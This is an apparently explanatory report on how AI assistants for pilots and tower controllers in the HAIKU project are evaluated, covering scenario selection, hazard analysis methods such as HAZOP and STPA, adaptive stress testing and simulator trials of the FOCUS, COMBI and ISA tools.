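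Robert Yin's textbook *Case Study Research* distinguishes generalising to a population from generalising to a theory. In Yin's approach, a researcher chooses a second case because the theory predicts the same result there, or a different result for a stated reason. Suppose the theory is that controllers catch ISA's errors because they can see the whole runway and both aircraft. Results should then be similar at another small single-runway airport and worse in fog. Trials in both settings would test the theory, but they would not show the share of airports where ISA is safe.

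All these types assume a population of cases to choose from. Seawright and Gerring state that researchers who know little or nothing about the population cannot use their techniques. This is a serious problem for AI assistants in aviation, since hardly any are in service. HAIKU's 17 concepts could roughly substitute for that population. If the project rated each concept on a few scales, such as authority, time pressure and the harm a wrong answer could do, readers could see which combinations the six use cases don't cover.

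### NLR's seven-step cycle

For the second choice, Stroeve and colleagues offer the most explicit procedure. They developed it at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) as part of the HUCAN project on certification. It has seven steps:

1. Set the objectives, scope and criteria. For ISA, the assessors asked whether performance would be better or worse than in today's tower.
2. Describe the whole system, including the airport, the people, their procedures, the AI and the other equipment, and write down all assumptions.
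3. List "varying conditions", meaning anything that can disturb or alter the operation. They range from normal sensor errors and reaction times to extreme weather and equipment failure.
4. Combine these conditions into critical scenarios, each with a serious effect on at least one area of performance.
5. Assess each area of performance on the scenarios, with methods from a toolbox.
6. Compare the results with the criteria, rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and consider all the areas together.
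7. Where the uncertainty is too great for a verdict, gather more data or improve the methods, and return to step 5.

The full method covers ten areas of performance: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and societal and environmental sustainability. Assessors can use one scenario for several of them. If ISA gives wrong advice and a near-collision follows, they can ask whether the controller had time to notice, who was responsible for the tool, and whom a court might hold liable. They can also find conflicts between areas. For example, adapting ISA to each controller's style might improve efficiency, but controllers would then work to different margins, which could complicate teamwork and training.

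Moving from step 3 to step 4 requires the most judgement. Stroeve and colleagues give eight examples of varying conditions for ISA, including a blocked radio channel, a shift handover and a pilot who misunderstands a change and enters the runway without clearance. These eight conditions can be combined into 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, not counting variations in traffic or weather. The assessors reduce the number by clustering similar conditions, and they published two critical scenarios as illustrations. They have not yet compared their method's results with those of other approaches, so it is unclear how many important combinations it misses.

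### Hazards, incidents, experts and traffic records

Hazard analysis is the most common starting point. Specialists divide the operation into parts, ask how each part could fail or mislead the others, and turn the answers into scenarios. For ISA, Kirwan and colleagues used the SHELL model, which divides the work into software (including procedures), hardware, environment and people ("liveware"). They wrote one scenario for each:

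- An arriving aircraft speeds up and ISA changes the order, which the controller either follows or refuses.
- The connection between ISA and the display fails, so the controller continues to see an old order.
- Aircraft from a flying school appear on radar without notice. They have no electronic strips, and ISA leaves them out of the order.
- A new controller takes over while ISA is changing the order.

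The four categories prevent analysts from writing four versions of the same problem. They do not show how often each problem arises, and a single scenario covers only a small part of its category.

The re-routing assistant's developers used a different form of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (Dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) treats the pilot and the assistant together as the system under study. The team diagrammed who controls what and looked for hazardous interactions. STPA can find scenarios in which nothing has broken. For instance, the assistant might recommend an airport that suits a plan the crew has already abandoned. The team ran exploratory simulations alongside the analysis, before a planned trial in a high-fidelity simulator.

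Scenarios taken from past incidents are known to be possible. On 4 February 2023, in fog at Austin, Texas, a tower controller cleared a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 to take off ahead of a FedEx Boeing 767 that was landing on the same runway. The 737 took longer to depart than the controller had assumed. The FedEx crew broke off their landing, and the two aircraft passed less than 200 feet apart. To test ISA with this incident, an assessor would recreate the conditions that mattered (fog, a close arrival and a slow departure) at Alicante and let ISA calculate its order from a normal departure time.

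Incident records contain no failures of assistants that have never been in service, and they depend on what people report. Stroeve and colleagues include safety studies and lists of hazards among the possible sources of varying conditions. For ISA, however, they mention only brainstorming, the hazard session and the simulator trials, so incident records seem to have played little direct part.

Expert judgement fills some of this gap. An assessor asks each controller separately which situations worry them, pools the answers, and has the group rank them by plausibility and consequence. ISA's designers similarly showed controllers still images of the display early on and discussed heavy traffic, poor weather and emergencies with them. Controllers know local problems that no general checklist would include, and their training syllabus already collects such situations. But their experience is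 with today's equipment. The group's membership matters too. ISA's hazard session had no data scientists and considered only the interaction between the controller and the display.

An assessor can sample scenarios from real traffic instead of having experts choose them. The assessor obtains radar and flight records for a long period, perhaps a year, divides them into hours and draws some at random. Drawing separately from each season, landing direction and level of traffic ensures that the sample includes all of them. The assessor should use records that were not used to train the AI. ISA's landing-time model learned from simulated training exercises, so a sample of those exercises would leave out any situations missing from the model's training data.

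Flight testers make a similar distinction between scripted and unscripted trials. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes both for equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft. In developmental tests, crews fly scripted encounters in controlled airspace. These tests reveal design problems but are not intended to show that the system meets rigorous safety requirements. In operational tests, airline pilots fly with a fairly mature system for an extended period and encounter whatever traffic comes along. Operational tests give a better picture of normal service, but a dangerous encounter may never occur during them.

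### Adaptive stress testing

A computer can also search for failures. In adaptive stress testing, a program repeatedly runs a simulation and learns which sequences of events lead to a failure. It looks for the most probable of these sequences.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies the technique to ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the FAA was then developing to replace TCAS. The researchers tested several prototypes in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. They also ran a differential version of the technique, which searches for situations where one system fails and the other does not. They reported the results to the ACAS X developers, who could use them to improve the design and assess its risks.

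*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the aircraft problem in more detail. The search proceeds as follows:

1. The researchers define the failure. For ACAS X, it is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.
2. They build a simulator with random elements, such as sensor errors and the responses of pilots.
3. At each moment of a run, the search program chooses the "seeds" that determine the simulator's random numbers. It can therefore steer events without controlling each aircraft directly.
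4. The program receives a score. A run that ends without a near-collision incurs an infinite penalty. Other runs score higher the more probable their events are.
5. The program uses the scores to choose better seeds, and repeats the process many times.

The score uses logarithms, which turn the product of many small probabilities into a sum:

*log P(run) = log P(step 1) + log P(step 2) + … + log P(step n)*

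Each probability is conditional on what has already happened in the run. Suppose ISA could contribute to a runway conflict in two ways. In the first, an unusual wind (probability 0.05) coincides with a distracted controller (0.1) and a slow departure (0.2). The score is the sum of the base-10 logarithms, −1.3 − 1 − 0.7 = −3, or one chance in 1,000. The second requires only a radar fault with a probability of 0.00001, which scores −5. The search would rank the first higher, although a human analyst might think of the radar fault sooner because it is a single, dramatic cause.

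The technique is useful because ordinary random simulation is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, an analyst needs about a million runs to see one. A search can find it much sooner by concentrating on sequences that seem likely to lead to failure. However, the search gives no direct estimate of how often failures occur, because it chooses runs for their outcome. A search that finds no failures also does not prove that none exist.

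For ISA, the main obstacle is realistically modelling when a controller looks at the display, hesitates or disagrees. Researchers can measure sensor errors and put them into a simulator, but a poor controller model would lead the search to failures that are probable only in the simulator. A search program could use the computer model of runway operations that Stroeve and colleagues propose. Meanwhile, without a controller model, developers could search the landing-time model alone for plausible aircraft approaches that produce the largest errors.

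### Who supplies the correct answer

A scenario can reveal an error only if someone can establish what the right answer was. Some of ISA's output is easy to check. A prediction that an aircraft will land in 120 seconds can be compared with the actual landing time. The runway order is harder to check because several orders may be safe.

In the first evaluation of ISA, the assessors compared its sequences with those that controllers produced in sequencing exercises. Later trials showed that controllers had different working styles, some more cautious than others, and that they felt ISA was a bit conservative. A mismatch between the sequences could therefore be ISA's error, the controller's error or a difference in style.

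In one of Stroeve and colleagues' critical scenarios, a departing aircraft is first in the order and an arriving aircraft second. ISA calculates that the arrival will come too soon and moves it to first place. The controller disagrees and clears the departure to take off. The arriving aircraft may have to go around if ISA's estimate is right, but if it is wrong, the controller has avoided a needless delay. An expert who sees only the display at the moment of the decision can't tell whether the estimate is right.

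The most objective remedy is to simulate the aircraft in both orders and measure the gap between them. Assessors should repeat each run with faster and slower pilots, since a risky decision can turn out well by luck. Spacing rules are a second check, since they rule out any order that controllers aren't allowed to accept. Assessors need a panel for the remaining cases.

Panel members should answer separately, before they see ISA's order or one another's, because people tend to move towards an answer they have already seen. They can then discuss their differences and agree on a set of acceptable orders, which suits this task better than a single correct one. A majority vote would be a poor way to settle disputes about safety, so if one controller out of five gives a specific reason why an order is dangerous, the assessors should simulate that order. The panel should also include controllers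 who did not help to design the tool.

Panel members disagree with each other, which limits what an agreement score can show. Suppose two controllers independently choose the same order in 80 situations out of 100. If ISA also matches the first controller in 80, it agrees with that controller as often as a colleague does, so it would be misleading to report the 20 mismatches as a 20% error rate. But the score does not show that ISA is as safe as the colleague, because ISA's mismatches might include a dangerous order while the colleague's might all be matters of taste.

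### Ten scenarios for the tower tool

Suppose an assessor can test ISA in only ten scenarios. The first five below come from the published hazard analyses. The other five are invented examples of what a random draw from a year of Alicante traffic might produce.

| From hazard analysis | From traffic records |
|---|---|
| 1. A distraction hides a change of order from the controller | 6. A quiet winter evening with no changes of order |
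| 2. ISA wrongly reports that an arrival is too fast | 7. A busy August morning with many small changes |
| 3. The connection to the display fails and an old order remains | 8. An afternoon when the wind shifts and the landing direction reverses |
| 4. A new controller takes over during a change of order | 9. An hour in which several departures miss their take-off slots |
| 5. Flying-school aircraft appear without notice | 10. A midday hour of steady traffic with one slow-taxiing aircraft |

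The hazard set misses problems that build up from harmless events. No single change in scenario 7 is dangerous, but a controller who sees the strips blink every few minutes may begin to ignore them. The set also misses scenario 8, in which the landing direction changes and ISA has to switch between its two landing-time models, one for each direction. Such a change is routine at an airport, so it is easy to overlook in a search for failures. Stroeve and colleagues do not include it among their example conditions.

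The traffic set has different gaps. Scenarios 2 and 3 cannot come from past records, because ISA was not running when those aircraft flew. Distractions occur in real towers, but radar does not record where a controller is looking. Scenario 5 could be in the records and still be missed by the random sample. If flying-school aircraft appear without notice in one hour out of 200, the chance that five random hours include such an event is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%.

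Traffic records also lose some of their realism once a trial begins, because they show what the aircraft did under the instructions controllers gave on the day. If ISA proposes a different instruction and the controller accepts it, the recorded flight paths no longer apply, and the simulator has to generate new ones.

Both sets miss combinations of events, such as a reversal of the landing direction during a handover while a flying-school aircraft is missing from ISA's order. An automated search could find this combination if the simulator included all three events with reasonable probabilities. With a limit of ten scenarios, the assessor could replace scenario 10, which resembles much of what the other traffic hours already contain, with the worst plausible combination the search finds.

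## Expert review and hazard analysis

Hazard analysis supplies many of the scenarios for simulator trials. HAIKU's teams also used it, along with expert review, to improve their designs. In an expert review, a human factors specialist takes the design team through a list of questions about the assistant. In a hazard analysis, a similar group works out how the assistant could fail or mislead its user. Kirwan and colleagues estimate that each analysis takes one to five days plus preparation, a small fraction of the effort of a simulator trial.

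### The HAIKU requirements

The requirements are based on a human performance framework already used in European air traffic management. Kirwan and colleagues added questions about trust, explanations and AI failure, which brought the set to 160 questions in nine areas by 2024. The version in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* has 165 questions in eight areas, and 51 of them also appear in EASA's guidance. Many of the others cover topics outside EASA's current focus, such as staffing and wellbeing.

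| Area | Questions | Example, in shortened form |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do end users take part in identifying hazards? |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | If the AI switches tasks, can the human reject one? |
| Sense-making | 44 | Can the user see data that the AI ignored? |
| Communication | 21 | Does the user know the limits of the AI's language abilities? |
| Teamworking | 11 | Are there enough skilled staff to recover if the AI fails? |
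| Errors and failure management | 13 | Has the user seen wrong AI advice in simulator training? |
| Competencies and training | 18 | Has the project dealt with the risk that users lose skills? |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Are users comfortable with their legal liability? |

(These counts add up to 167, two more than the stated total.)

For each question, the review team records yes, no, not applicable or "to be decided", and writes a justification. If the design fails a requirement that applies to it, the team has to change the design.

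Kirwan applied the set to the startle assistant, the re-routing assistant and ISA between December 2023 and January 2025, usually spending a full day with each design team. The review of the startle assistant, which directs a startled pilot's attention to the right instruments, raised 27 issues for the designers to consider or test. The design team then refined how the display shows whether the assistant is on or off, the use of spoken guidance, and the measurement of workload. The team also considered how the pilot could keep an overview of the emergency, whether the assistant might interfere with other alerts, and whether to adapt it to individual pilots.

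The last two areas contain 43 questions, about a quarter of the set. Many had no answer yet because nobody had designed the training or decided how an airline would staff such a cockpit. Kirwan expects teams to start serious work on the training questions from technology readiness level 7, and this prototype was at about level 5.

The written justifications are often more informative than the answers. One question covers both whether users trust the AI without over-trusting it and whether anyone has taught them to recognise its malfunctions. The recorded answer for the three prototypes is yes, but according to the justification, users received no such teaching. The answer to whether users can detect the AI's errors is also yes, but it is based only on cases in which pilots noticed something wrong.

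The review of ISA had similar problems. Kirwan and colleagues report that the answer was yes when the review asked whether the display makes clear that an alert has been resolved, because arrows mark the new order. But the same entry notes that some participants missed the arrows in the first simulation. The team marked a question about fatigue from prolonged use as not applicable, reasoning that ISA requires no sustained performance. That might be right for occasional use, but not for a controller who works with ISA through a busy shift. A simple count of yes answers would therefore overstate how well the designs met the requirements.

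### HAZOP on one function of the tower tool

All three design teams also carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, with pilots or controllers who had used the prototypes in simulations. A HAZOP usually runs as follows:

1. The team chooses one function and agrees on its "design intent", meaning what it should do and under what conditions.
2. The chair picks a guide word, such as "no", "late" or "part of", and the team turns it into a specific deviation from the intent.
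3. The team looks for causes, and drops the deviation if it finds no credible one.
4. It traces the consequences, first assuming that no safeguard works.
5. It lists the existing safeguards and judges whether they are enough.
6. If they are not, it recommends a change or assigns someone to investigate.
7. It repeats the process with the next guide word, and then with the next function.

The first step, defining the design intent, is easy to rush. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, warns that teams will miss scenarios if they do not define it fully. If a team defines ISA's intent as "display the current runway order", an order that leaves out an aircraft could satisfy that definition. A fuller version would be "display an up-to-date order that includes every aircraft due to use the runway and leaves safe spacing between them".

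The table shows the fuller version. The "no" and "part of" rows draw on failure scenarios from Kirwan and colleagues, and the other three rows are invented examples.

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The display receives no new order | The connection to ISA fails | The controller follows an old order | Radar and the view from the tower; possible addition: a connection warning |
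| Part of | The order omits an aircraft | A flying-school aircraft has no electronic strip | The controller relies on a gap that does not exist | The controller adds a strip by hand; possible addition: ISA places it in the order |
| Late | The new order appears after the controller has decided | Radar data arrive late | The clearance contradicts the display | The controller can reject the change; possible addition: a warning about old data |
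| More | The order changes too often | Predicted landing times fluctuate slightly | The controller starts to ignore the blinking numbers | Possible addition: ISA makes no change that gains only a few seconds |
| Other than | The order leaves too little spacing | Unusual wind misleads the landing-time model | Two aircraft come too close | The controller's judgement; possible addition: an independent spacing check |

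A team can fill in such a table in an hour or two and identify several useful changes. For instance, Kirwan and colleagues' analysis of a shift handover led to a recommendation to add a short briefing about ISA to the handover checklist.

The last column needs the most caution. In the "other than" row, the safeguard is the controller's judgement, which nobody has yet tested with wrong advice, and HAZOP has no step for testing it. The table also gives no frequencies, so the row for a failed connection would read the same whether the connection failed once a week or once in ten years. Teams can add likelihood ratings, but these would be opinions because ISA has no service record.

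Quantifying the risks would not settle whether an assistant is safe either. According to *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, a review in *Safety Science*, many industries use quantitative risk analysis, but researchers have paid much less attention to whether its results are valid.

### STPA and unsafe control actions

HAZOP starts from a function and asks how it could deviate from its intent. STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed and the re-routing assistant's team used, starts from the accident. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as two aircraft too close together on the runway. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, and look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. There are four kinds, illustrated here for the controller at Alicante:

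- **Not taking a necessary action:** the controller does not send an arriving aircraft around while another aircraft is on the runway.
- **Taking an unsafe action:** the controller clears a departure when an arrival is too close.
- **Acting at the wrong time:** the controller clears a departure 20 seconds after deciding to, when the gap has already begun to close.
- **Stopping too soon or continuing too long:** the controller leaves a departing aircraft waiting on the runway while an arrival approaches.

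The analysts next ask why a competent controller might do each of these things. Suppose ISA moves an arrival ahead of a departure two seconds before the controller speaks. The controller, who has already read the old order and looked away, clears the departure. ISA's estimate was right, the display worked and the controller followed the order they had read, so the danger came only from the timing. A HAZOP team might miss this because the new order was neither wrong nor late. An STPA team is more likely to find it because it also examines when it would be unsafe for ISA to change the order.

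HAZOP is still useful alongside STPA because it needs less preparation and operational staff can take part without learning to draw control diagrams. Kirwan considers HAZOP less structured than STPA but still insightful, and quicker to adapt.

Researchers have compared the two methods in other industries. VTT, a Finnish research organisation, reviewed both, along with two older methods, for nuclear plant control systems. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (2023) applied both to the same port machinery. Comparisons like these can help a team choose a method and can reveal hazards that only one method found, but not hazards that both missed.

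### Do different teams find the same hazards?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from hospitals, where staff use a related method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways each step of a process could fail and score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined the work of two teams that had each analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Direct observation showed that the teams had described the process accurately, but other health professionals named failures that the teams had missed. Neither team had included omitted doses, the most common failure in the hospital trust's incident reports. *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), an earlier paper by the same researchers and colleagues, found that only about 17% of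 the failures were common to both teams.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared a healthcare version of FMEA with the Structured What If Technique, which relies on broader prompts, at a clinic for patients taking anticoagulant drugs. The workshops identified 72 risks with FMEA and 61 with the Structured What If Technique, and each method missed more than half of the risks that the other found. These risks also overlapped little with those identified in earlier incident investigations and staff interviews.

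The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

*estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists*

Potts and colleagues' lists could have shared at most 30 risks, just under half of 61. With 30 in common, the lists would contain 103 different risks, and the estimated total would be 61 × 72 ÷ 30, or about 146. Neither workshop would then have found the remaining 43 or so. A smaller overlap would raise that number.

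This estimate depends mainly on the assumption that a risk on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Obvious risks tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, which makes the estimate too low. Using two different methods may raise it, because each method favours certain kinds of risk. Still, the calculation takes little effort, and a project could apply it to an assistant by having two separate teams analyse the same prototype. The published accounts of HAIKU's reviews describe one team for each assistant, so the calculation can't be done from them.

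In a test of STPA and two other methods for analyzing whole systems, STPA identified the most risks. But all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability when the same analysts repeated their work, and only weak to moderate validity when compared against a reference list.

None of these results comes from an AI assistant in a cockpit or tower. Aviation teams might agree more often, because pilots and controllers follow stricter procedures than hospital staff. But they face an added difficulty, because nobody yet has a good account of how such assistants fail. Kirwan identifies two gaps in what analysts know. They know AI's general weaknesses, such as biased data and unusual inputs, but cannot predict when a particular model will show them in a particular operation. They also know that people become complacent, but not which designs make this likely. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025),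 of the engineering consultancy Synoptix, likewise argue that poor understanding of AI failure modes prevents teams from identifying risks early. Kirwan suggests studying people and AI together in months-long simulations.

*Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, a Dalhousie University thesis, finds that researchers seldom validate hazard analyses and that practitioners lack clear guidance on how to do it. It proposes 15 tests to check whether a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is comprehensive, accurate and credible. STPA experts welcomed the proposal in interviews, but no one has yet shown that the tests catch poor analyses in practice.

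### How well tested are the requirements?

The evidence for HAIKU's requirements also consists largely of favourable opinions. Kirwan developed the requirements, ran the evaluation and reported the results. The design teams found the process "useful and even provocative", and Kirwan concluded that the approach appears fit for purpose.

That is reasonable evidence that designers will tolerate a day of questions and find it useful, but weak evidence that the questions uncover the faults that matter. Participants in Potts and colleagues' workshops also found them useful, though each workshop missed most of what the other found. People who take part in a review can judge whether the discussion helped them, but they cannot know what it left out.

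The study had no control group, so it can't show how many of the 27 issues the startle assistant's designers found only because of the requirements. They might have found many of them in an ordinary design meeting, especially as pilots had just tried the prototype and commented on it. The published results also don't show how many issues came from questions that aren't in EASA's guidance, so it is hard to say what the longer list adds.

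The evaluation also had no independent list of faults to compare with the results. A project could create one by planting, say, 20 realistic faults in a prototype, such as an alert that clears too early, a missing warning, or an explanation that names the wrong aircraft. One team would review the prototype with the HAIKU questions and another with EASA's guidance alone, for the same length of time. The organisers would count the planted and real faults each team found, and repeat the exercise with several teams because one good reviewer could determine the result of a single comparison. This would take perhaps a few weeks of staff time, a modest expense compared with a simulator trial.

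The best argument for the reviews is that they are meant to improve a design, not certify it. Kirwan wrote the questions to help designers, and argues that if human factors work starts late, training is the main remedy left for a poor design. According to CORDIS, HAIKU's interim reports to the use-case owners had the same purpose. A review can serve that purpose without being complete. It is worth holding if it finds half of the faults in a day, while the design is still easy to change.

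This defence is sound as long as only the design team uses the results, but others may use them too. The 51 questions shared with EASA cover points that a certification applicant must eventually address, and the European framework behind the HAIKU set allows a project to build a "Human Factors case" from its answers. A yes from an early review could then be used as evidence in a safety case without the justification that qualified it. To prevent this, a project could treat each early yes as provisional and name the measurement that would confirm it. For the arrows on ISA's display, that would be the proportion of order changes that controllers miss during a busy simulated shift.

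## Simulator trials with pilots and controllers

Simulator trials usually provide the measurements that could confirm a design review's answers. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, licensed pilots or controllers work in a realistic cockpit or control room with the assistant running, while researchers record their actions, eye movements and opinions. The most informative trials have a comparison condition, in which the same people do the same task without the assistant. Otherwise researchers can see that a pilot recovered from an emergency but can't tell whether the pilot would have recovered without the assistant.

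By February 2024, HAIKU had run a first round of trials for all six use cases, according to CORDIS. The trials of the three assistants for pilots and tower controllers differed greatly in kind.

### FOCUS: helping a startled pilot

HAIKU's startle assistant is called FOCUS, short for Flight Operational Companion for Unexpected Situations. Startle is a reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as the bang and flash of a lightning strike. Surprise is the emotion people feel when events don't match their expectations, and it can occur without startle. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* states that the mental disruption after a startle usually lasts about 20 seconds. In today's airliners a second pilot can keep flying during that time, but FOCUS is meant for a future cockpit with only one pilot.

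In this design, sensors measure the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and a machine-learning model uses these measurements to detect whether the pilot is startled. A green light in the cockpit and on the screens then brightens and dims in a ten-second cycle, and the pilot breathes in time with it. A wristband vibrates 60 times a minute to imitate a slow heartbeat.

The third part directs the pilot's attention. An eye tracker follows the pilot's gaze, and FOCUS keeps a score for each flight parameter, such as speed or altitude. The score falls while the pilot looks elsewhere, and also depends on how important the parameter is and how fast it is changing. A coloured box appears around the parameter when the score drops below one threshold, and becomes a red warning when the score drops below a second. The box disappears when the pilot looks at it. Kirwan describes a version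 that also uses standard emergency procedures to work out which instrument the pilot should check next, and adds no box if the pilot is already looking there. The pilot can switch the assistant off at any time.

In 2024, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues reported the first evaluation in *FOCUS*. Five male pilots each flew an Airbus A320 simulator alone. Four were qualified on the A320 and one on Boeing aircraft. After about 20 minutes of practice, all five flew a final approach during which lightning struck the aircraft and disconnected its automation. Three also flew a take-off after which loose cargo shifted and pitched the nose up (the other two ran out of time). The detection model did not exist yet, so an experimenter stood in for it. The researchers collected sensor data, filmed the pilots' faces, and used questionnaires and interviews. They describe no flights without FOCUS for comparison.

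The lightning strike succeeded in startling the pilots. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their startle at 7.0 on average and their surprise at 7.6, compared with 3.7 and 5 for the cargo shift. They found the attention guidance useful, rating it 3.85 out of 5 on average. One pilot had missed a change in speed and was glad that a box highlighted it. Another would have checked the same instruments anyway but thought the boxes saved time. But overall, the pilots were unsure whether FOCUS achieved its main purpose of limiting the harmful effects of startle.

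The trial was more useful as a test of the design. Pilots dealing with failed automation had little attention left for their breathing, and one did not start following the light until its last cycle. None of them noticed the wristband, although they had all felt it during practice. Once the emergency began, they also ignored the screen that explained what FOCUS was doing.

The red boxes, which were meant to draw pilots' attention back to neglected instruments, caused the most serious problem. The eye tracker repeatedly failed to detect that pilots were looking at the heading and at their alignment with the runway, so the boxes for those stayed on. More boxes appeared as pilots neglected other instruments, and some pilots no longer knew where to look first.

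The difficulty with breathing also arises without FOCUS. *Recovery from startle and surprise* examines a method that pilots apply without an assistant, and finds a "startle paradox" in which such techniques are hardest to use when they would help most. Some pilots who skipped the method said they had felt an urge to act quickly. An automatic prompt can remind a pilot to breathe, but the pilot still needs spare attention to follow it.

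Kirwan reports that HAIKU has since completed two real-time simulations in which airline pilots faced a lightning strike, and that FOCUS helped startled pilots quickly regain awareness of the situation and control of the aircraft. This short summary gives no recovery times or comparison with unaided pilots, so it does little to resolve the first five pilots' doubts. A stronger test would measure how long pilots take to check speed and altitude, and how far the aircraft strays from its path in that time, with and without FOCUS.

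It is also unclear whether FOCUS already includes a startle detector. Kirwan describes a trained model as part of the system, but *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by several of FOCUS's developers, lists automatic detection as a future feature. The review may describe only the first prototype. Until someone publishes results for the detector in a cockpit, a safety case should treat it as untested.

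### Telling startle from surprise

Some evidence on detection comes from laboratory recordings of 34 people with no flying experience, used in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025). Each person spent seven minutes on a desktop task that imitates a pilot's workload, with tracking, radio messages, system monitoring and fuel-like resources to manage. Five minutes in, half heard a 100-decibel noise meant to startle them, while the other half saw the display's colours reverse, which was meant to surprise them. Sensors recorded heart activity, blood flow, skin conductance and breathing.

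The researchers trained one model on each of the four signals and combined the models' predictions by vote. In the best results, this method distinguished startle from surprise with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With a third class, an ordinary period before the event, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

These percentages come from very few people. There were 17 examples of each event, and the researchers kept 20% for testing. That leaves about seven test examples for distinguishing startle from surprise, so 85.7% means an average of six right out of seven. The researchers also tried four lengths of recording, three kinds of model and six ways of using the signals. The reported figures are the best of these 72 combinations, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

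Heart and skin signals differ from person to person, so if the same person appears in both the training and the test data, a model may partly learn to recognise the individual. Sharma and colleagues split their data by example rather than by person. Each person experienced only one event, so the test comparing startle with surprise still used people who were not in the training data. The three-class test also included ordinary periods from the same recordings as the events, so one person's calm period could be in the training data and their startle in the test data. This overlap could raise the model's score, or lower it, since a model that recognised the person might wrongly label the startle as calm. Keeping all of each person's data in either the training set or the test set would remove this doubt.

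The models may also have learned to distinguish sounds from altered screens rather than startle from surprise, because the startling event was a brief sound and the surprising one was a visual change that lasted until the end of the session. In a cockpit, a lightning strike produces a bang, a flash and surprise together.

A detector would also have to run for the whole flight. Suppose it checks the signals every three seconds and misclassifies 5% of ordinary moments as startle. Over a two-hour flight, it would make 2,400 checks and raise about 120 false alarms. The developers could reduce these by requiring several alarms in a row, but each extra check would take up three of the 20 seconds in which the pilot needs help.

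### COMBI: choosing another airport

COMBI, HAIKU's re-routing assistant, helps a crew whose destination has become unavailable. It considers factors such as remaining fuel, runway length, weather and passengers' connections. The pilot chooses which of three goals matters most: passenger comfort, airline profit or the pilots' "cognitive comfort", meaning a lighter mental load. COMBI then proposes routes and scores each against the three goals.

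The most quoted figure for COMBI is a reduction from 12–15 minutes to less than one. Kirwan gives 12–15 minutes as the time a crew can take to find a suitable airport, and under a minute as COMBI's calculation time. The second number is therefore a computing time, and nobody obtained it by timing crews. A fair comparison would be

*time with COMBI = calculation + reading the options + checking them + agreeing on one*.

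If the calculation takes one minute and the crew then spends three minutes on each of three airports, the total is ten minutes. COMBI would then save two to five minutes, not the eleven or more implied by the headline figures. Crews might also use the saved time to make a better choice, which could matter more than making a faster one.

The published evaluation did not involve flying. Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, took six airline pilots through a simple mock-up of the interface and asked them to think aloud. The pilots had a flight plan from Marseille to Munich and four sets of weather, one for each season. They tried three versions of the assistant, matched to EASA's levels:

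| Version | What it offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support (1B) | Three routes | Rated most useful overall; pilots took longer to decide |
| Cooperation (2A) | One route for minor threats, otherwise three | Rated least useful; pilots decided quickly |
| Collaboration (2B) | Two routes: a "best compromise" and one with the "least negative impact" on the other goals | Rated second; pilots took longer to decide |

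The pilots preferred the version of the assistant with the least authority, mainly because it gave them several options. Hentati and colleagues had expected each step up in authority to improve decisions. All three versions scored above 5 out of 10 for usefulness compared with being alone in the cockpit, but the pilots had to imagine that comparison. Their trust in AI averaged 2.75 out of 5 and did not change after they saw the assistant. Because the study had only six participants, the team treats all of these results as trends.

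Pilots decided quickly with the cooperative version, but speed can be a misleading measure of success. Hentati and colleagues suggest that pilots may have accepted the single route even when it was not the best one for them. An assistant that offers only one answer can speed up a decision simply because the pilot has no alternatives to compare.

The mock-up also showed safety as a grey bar fixed at 100% for every route, because the assistant was supposed to propose only safe ones. That is reasonable in a test of how pilots express their goals. In service, however, the crew might rely on the bar to mean that a route is safe, and COMBI's data about a runway or a fuel reserve could be wrong.

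### ISA: ordering traffic on one runway

HAIKU tested ISA, the tower tool, in the most realistic setting of the three, with licensed controllers in a high-fidelity simulator. It compared ISA's runway orders with the controllers' own. It also tested ISA's explanations separately during the first 18 months, according to CORDIS.

These sessions produced design advice and opinions. Kirwan lists better runway use and fewer go-arounds among the reasons for building ISA, not as trial results. To measure these effects, researchers could give each controller two equally busy sets of traffic, one with ISA and one without. They could then count landings, departures and go-arounds, and measure the smallest gaps between aircraft. Half the controllers should start with ISA and half without it, so that practice does not favour either condition.

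The gaps matter most for safety. If ISA increased the number of movements per hour but the smallest gaps shrank, the airport would have gained capacity by reducing its safety margin, and an average satisfaction score would not show that.

### Predicting go-arounds

SafeOPS, a European project that ran in 2021 and 2022, studied whether machine learning could warn a tower controller that an approaching aircraft was likely to go around. With enough notice, the controller could hold a departing aircraft that would otherwise climb into the same airspace.

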